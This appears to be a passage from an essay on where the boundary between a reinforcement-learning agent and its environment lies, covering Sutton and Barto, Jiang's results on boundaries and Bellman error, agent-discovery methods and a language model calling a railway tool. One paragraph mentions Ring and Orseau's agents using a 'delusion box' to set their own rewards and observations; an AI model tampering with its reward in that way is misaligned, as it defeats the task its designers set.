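*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the usual rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This usually puts the boundary well inside the body. A robot's motors and sensing hardware belong to its environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The lamp robot's program can't set the charge on its camera chip arbitrarily, so the lens, the chip and the cable are all outside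 the agent.

The rule depends on what the agent controls, not what it knows. A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. A robot's camera likewise counts as outside the agent, even if the agent has a perfect theory of how the camera works.

Sutton and Barto also put the computation of reward outside the agent, although it presumably happens inside the robot's or animal's body. They argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The designer has to build the machine to meet this requirement, and may fail. Ring and Orseau's agents could use their delusion box to set their own rewards and the rest of their observations. Under a strict reading of Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent can change arbitrarily is part of the agent, including the box's output. The agent would then have no observations while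 the box replaced everything that came from outside.

A strict reading also causes trouble for the program itself. A trained neural network usually can't rewrite its own weights, the numbers that determine how it processes its input, so most of the network would fall outside the agent too. Sutton and Barto don't take the rule that far. They say that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice a designer settles it by choosing the states, actions and rewards for a task. (A state here is whatever representation of its situation the agent receives, so it does the work of an observation.)

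One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has sensors that detect cans and components that interpret the sensor readings. But the learning agent inside it receives only one of two states, a high or low battery charge, and uses this to decide whether to search, wait or recharge. The agent gets a reward for each can collected, but its states contain no information about cans. In a more complicated robot, several agents may run at once, and one agent's decisions can be part of the states that another receives.

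An exercise in the chapter is about where a driver's actions begin. The actions could be defined as movements of the wheel and pedals, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to go. The reader has to say whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions or whether any of them may be chosen freely.

### From pixels to features

Jiang works out in detail the consequences of the same question about observations, starting with programs that play Atari video games. A preliminary step shrinks the detailed picture that the game produces. A neural network then passes the smaller picture through several layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer estimates how much reward each action will bring.

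The program observes the small picture if the shrinking step belongs to the environment, and the original screen if that step belongs to the agent. The designer could also put the boundary after several layers of the network. The early layers are then part of the environment, like a lens, and the observation is a list of features, such as numbers that respond to an edge or a moving ball. Or the designer could put the boundary behind the screen, at the memory of the computer that simulates the game.

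The program receives the same pictures, performs the same calculations and selects the same actions whichever of these choices the designer makes. But the choice changes some of the quantities that theorists use to judge the program. One is the optimal policy, which is the rule for assigning actions to observations that has the highest expected total reward. Another is the Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent the program's estimates of future reward are. The estimate for the present situation should equal, on average, the next reward plus the estimate for the best action in the next situation (usually discounted for delay), and the Bellman error is the size of any discrepancy.

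Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The program can take only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B and then ends the episode. The program estimates the reward as 0.5 in both. Suppose A and B are two camera images that the robot's early layers turn into the same features. If the boundary is at the images, the estimate is 0.5 too low for A and 0.5 too high for B, so the mean squared error is 0.25. If the boundary is at the features, there is only one situation, in which the action earns a reward of 1 half the time, so the estimate is exactly right and the error is zero.

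The choice also affects a standard guarantee about the program's performance. With the boundary at the features, theory guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. With the boundary at the images, the guarantee drops to

0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5,

which is worthless because no reward in the example is below zero. Jiang concludes that a program can't learn the Bellman error of a single set of estimates from ordinary data, since the data don't determine the boundary.

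The optimal policy can change as well. Jiang gives a general construction, illustrated here with invented numbers. A robot takes the left or right corridor, reaches image A or image B at the end, and presses one of two buttons. The first button earns a reward of 1 after A, the second earns 1 after B, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The left corridor leads to A 90 per cent of the time and the right corridor 60 per cent of the time. An agent that observes the images can always press the correct button, so both corridors are equally good. An agent that observes only the features, which are the same for A and B, should go left and press the first button, for an expected reward of 0.9, compared with at most 0.6 if it goes right.

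Going right is therefore optimal under one boundary and a mistake under the other. Jiang points out that this matters when one program learns by imitating another. An expert that sees the images gains nothing by choosing the left corridor over the right, so its example may be useless to a learner that has only the features.

The optimal policy makes the best possible use of the observations, so it depends on what the observations are. A robot that earns 0.9 has failed to use something it observed if it observes the images, but it has done as well as it could if it observes only the features. The two modellers who disagreed about whether a robot had misperceived a corridor or reasoned badly about an image faced the same choice about what to count as its observations.

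In the extreme case, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the state includes everything in the simulating computer's memory, even the source of its random numbers. An agent that observed all of this would know the result of every chance event in advance, so its optimal policy would be a poor standard for a program that sees only the screen. By contrast, the expected reward of a given policy from the start of the game is the same wherever the boundary is, because we can estimate it by running the program and adding up its rewards. Jiang also proves some guarantees that don't depend on the boundary, but doesn't recommend that theorists give up the ones that do.

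### Bohr's stick

Abel and colleagues use Jiang's results in a wider argument about agency. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior commitment, and that the four commitments together make up a reference frame.

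Their first illustration of a movable boundary is Bohr's stick, which Oskar Klein recorded in 1967. Someone who feels their way across a dark room with a stick observes the wall, as if the stick were a long finger, while someone who runs a hand along the stick to look for cracks observes the stick itself. The hand touches wood in both cases, so Quine's triggered receptors might be much the same.

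The example supports the claim that the boundary depends on what the person is doing, but that activity isn't arbitrary. An onlooker could often identify it from what the person does next. A person exploring the room changes direction when the stick meets something, while a person inspecting the stick turns it over.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other three conditions, because moving it picks out a different system, which would unsurprisingly have different properties. They reply that their case for frame-dependence doesn't rest on boundaries alone. This is a fair defence of a thesis about agency, but it helps less with observations, which depend mainly on the boundary. To show that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, they would also have to show that no plausible boundary is better than another, and their philosophical argument doesn't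 settle that.

### The variables in the model

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose to find agents by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions once those actions had different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

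0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the experimenters now put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, choosing the right side succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that can learn this over repeated trials switches to the left. This adaptation makes the mouse an agent. A thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, so it isn't an agent on its own, though the thermostat and its designers together are. Similarly, a policy that has stopped learning usually isn't an agent, but the process that trains it is.

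The experiments also produce a diagram, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first affects the second while the experimenter holds everything else in the model fixed. The variables with arrows into a decision represent the information available for it, so they are natural candidates for observations.

The method gives a clear answer for the lamp robot, but the answer depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose they are the lamp, the buffer and the robot's decision to press the switch. If we hold the buffer fixed, changing the lamp doesn't change the decision, so only the buffer has an arrow to the decision. If we leave the buffer out of the model, the lamp has that arrow instead. The robot's observation is therefore the last variable before the decision that the modeller has included.

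Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out the variable that an agent ultimately cares about, the method labels that variable's causes as the agent's goal. If the model leaves out a decision, the method labels the decision's effects as decisions. They advise modellers to choose variables they know how to measure and change, but warn that the level of detail may determine whether the method finds any agents.

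*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises another objection. The method requires the modeller to separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which the mouse chooses. But Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Whether a given causal structure contains an agent therefore depends on whether the modeller labels some of its variables as mechanisms.

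Some ways of drawing the boundary are nevertheless wrong. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning system made up of a critic, which estimates the reward for each action, and an actor, which uses those estimates to choose an action. In a detailed model, the actor and the critic are two agents, and the critic passes its estimates to the actor. In a coarser model, the whole system is one agent, and producing the estimates is a step in its internal processing. Kenton and colleagues accept both models, so the estimates can count as input from outside the agent or as part of its own reasoning. But they reject a third model, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is not, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

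### Ranking the boundaries

We could rank boundaries by how well the events at each one predict what the robot does. The contents of the buffer predict when the robot will press the switch better than the lamp does, because they stay reliable when a pixel sticks. The register from which the program reads the number is a better predictor still. Ranking by prediction alone therefore places the observation so far inward that it almost coincides with the decision. We can prevent this by also counting how hard it is to get the information, but that depends on who is predicting. For example, someone across the room can see the lamp but has no access to the register.

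*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* provides two measures that can be used to quantify control. An agent's plasticity is the information that flows from its observations to its actions, and its empowerment is the information that flows from its actions to its observations. Suppose the buffer matches the lamp 90 per cent of the time, the lamp is on half the time, and the robot presses the switch exactly when the buffer reads low. The buffer then provides 1 bit of information about the robot's action and the lamp provides about 0.53, so plasticity is higher if we count the buffer as the observation. Now suppose the robot's action completely determines the lamp's state. The action then provides 1 bit about the lamp and about 0.53 about the buffer, so empowerment is higher if we count the lamp as the observation. To use both measures, we would have to decide how much weight to give each.

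These measures also can't be used to tell which side of a boundary is observing. The paper's central result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. This follows from the symmetry that lets agents and environments exchange roles in the standard loop. The paper tentatively suggests that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero, but if the robot meets this condition, so does the room.

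Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest a looser standard than Sutton and Barto's absolute control. In their view, an agent's self extends to whatever it can reliably control and predict, which can include other agents that coordinate with it. A dependable camera could then be part of the robot, and the robot's observations would begin at the lens. If the camera's pixels began to stick, it might become another uncertain object in the robot's surroundings. The boundary would depend on facts about the machine that change over time, but someone would still have to decide how much reliability is enough.

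Such a standard also allows for agents without designers. *Open Ended Intelligence* objects that the standard model excludes the processes by which a boundary forms. An animal's boundary results from growth and evolution, and nobody chose it for the sake of a calculation.

The third basis for ranking, and the one designers mostly rely on, is usefulness, which depends on what they want the description for. This doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A designer who wants to know whether the robot is making the best use of its images has to put the boundary at the images, and one who wants to know whether its last few layers are making the best use of their features has to put it at the features.

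### A language model looks up a train

One current kind of agent is a language model that can call a web tool. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words or parts of words. The tokens available to it at any moment are its context. When someone asks whether the 9.15 train is running, the model writes a request, and a surrounding program sends it to the railway's server. The server looks up the train and returns a page of text. The program cuts the page to a fixed length, turns it into tokens and adds them to the context, and the model answers. The observation could be the event on the server, the returned text or the tokens.

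Suppose the railway has cancelled the train, but the tool fetches a copy of the page saved yesterday, and the model answers that the train is running. If the observation is the event on the server, the model observed nothing, because its request never reached the server. If the observation is the text or the tokens, the model observed an old page correctly, and its only mistake was to trust it. The choice between text and tokens matters if the conversion garbles the departure time, because the model then receives a false version of a correct text.

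Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the railway's records and the returned page are both outside the agent, since the model can't change either at will. The context is harder to classify, because it also contains the model's own words. If the model writes a sentence that looks exactly like a reply from the railway, those tokens are still actions, because the model chose them. To tell actions from observations, the surrounding program has to record where each token came from. Anyone who trains the model by reinforcement learning needs the same record, because the training has to reward only the tokens the model chose.

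Jiang's point applies to the step that shortens the page. Suppose the railway cancels half its trains and lists the cancellations at the bottom of the page, where the program cuts them off. The best possible policy answers correctly half the time if the cutting is part of the environment, but always if it is part of the agent, because the observation is then the full page. If the model can request the rest of the page, the best policy is always correct under either boundary, because it would make that request.

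If the modeller includes all three candidates, the method of Kenton and colleagues favours the tokens, because changing the server's records doesn't affect the answer if the tokens stay the same. But the language model converts its tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. If the modeller includes those numbers too, the observation moves inward again, from the tokens to the numbers, as it did in the Atari program.

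For most purposes, the returned text seems the best choice of observation. People can read it, and a record of it helps show whether a wrong answer came from the web or from the model. An engineer who suspects a fault in the conversion of text will need to look at the tokens. A traveller mainly wants to know whether the agent checked with the railway, and can reasonably treat the event on the server as what the agent observed, but only if the tool contacted the server.
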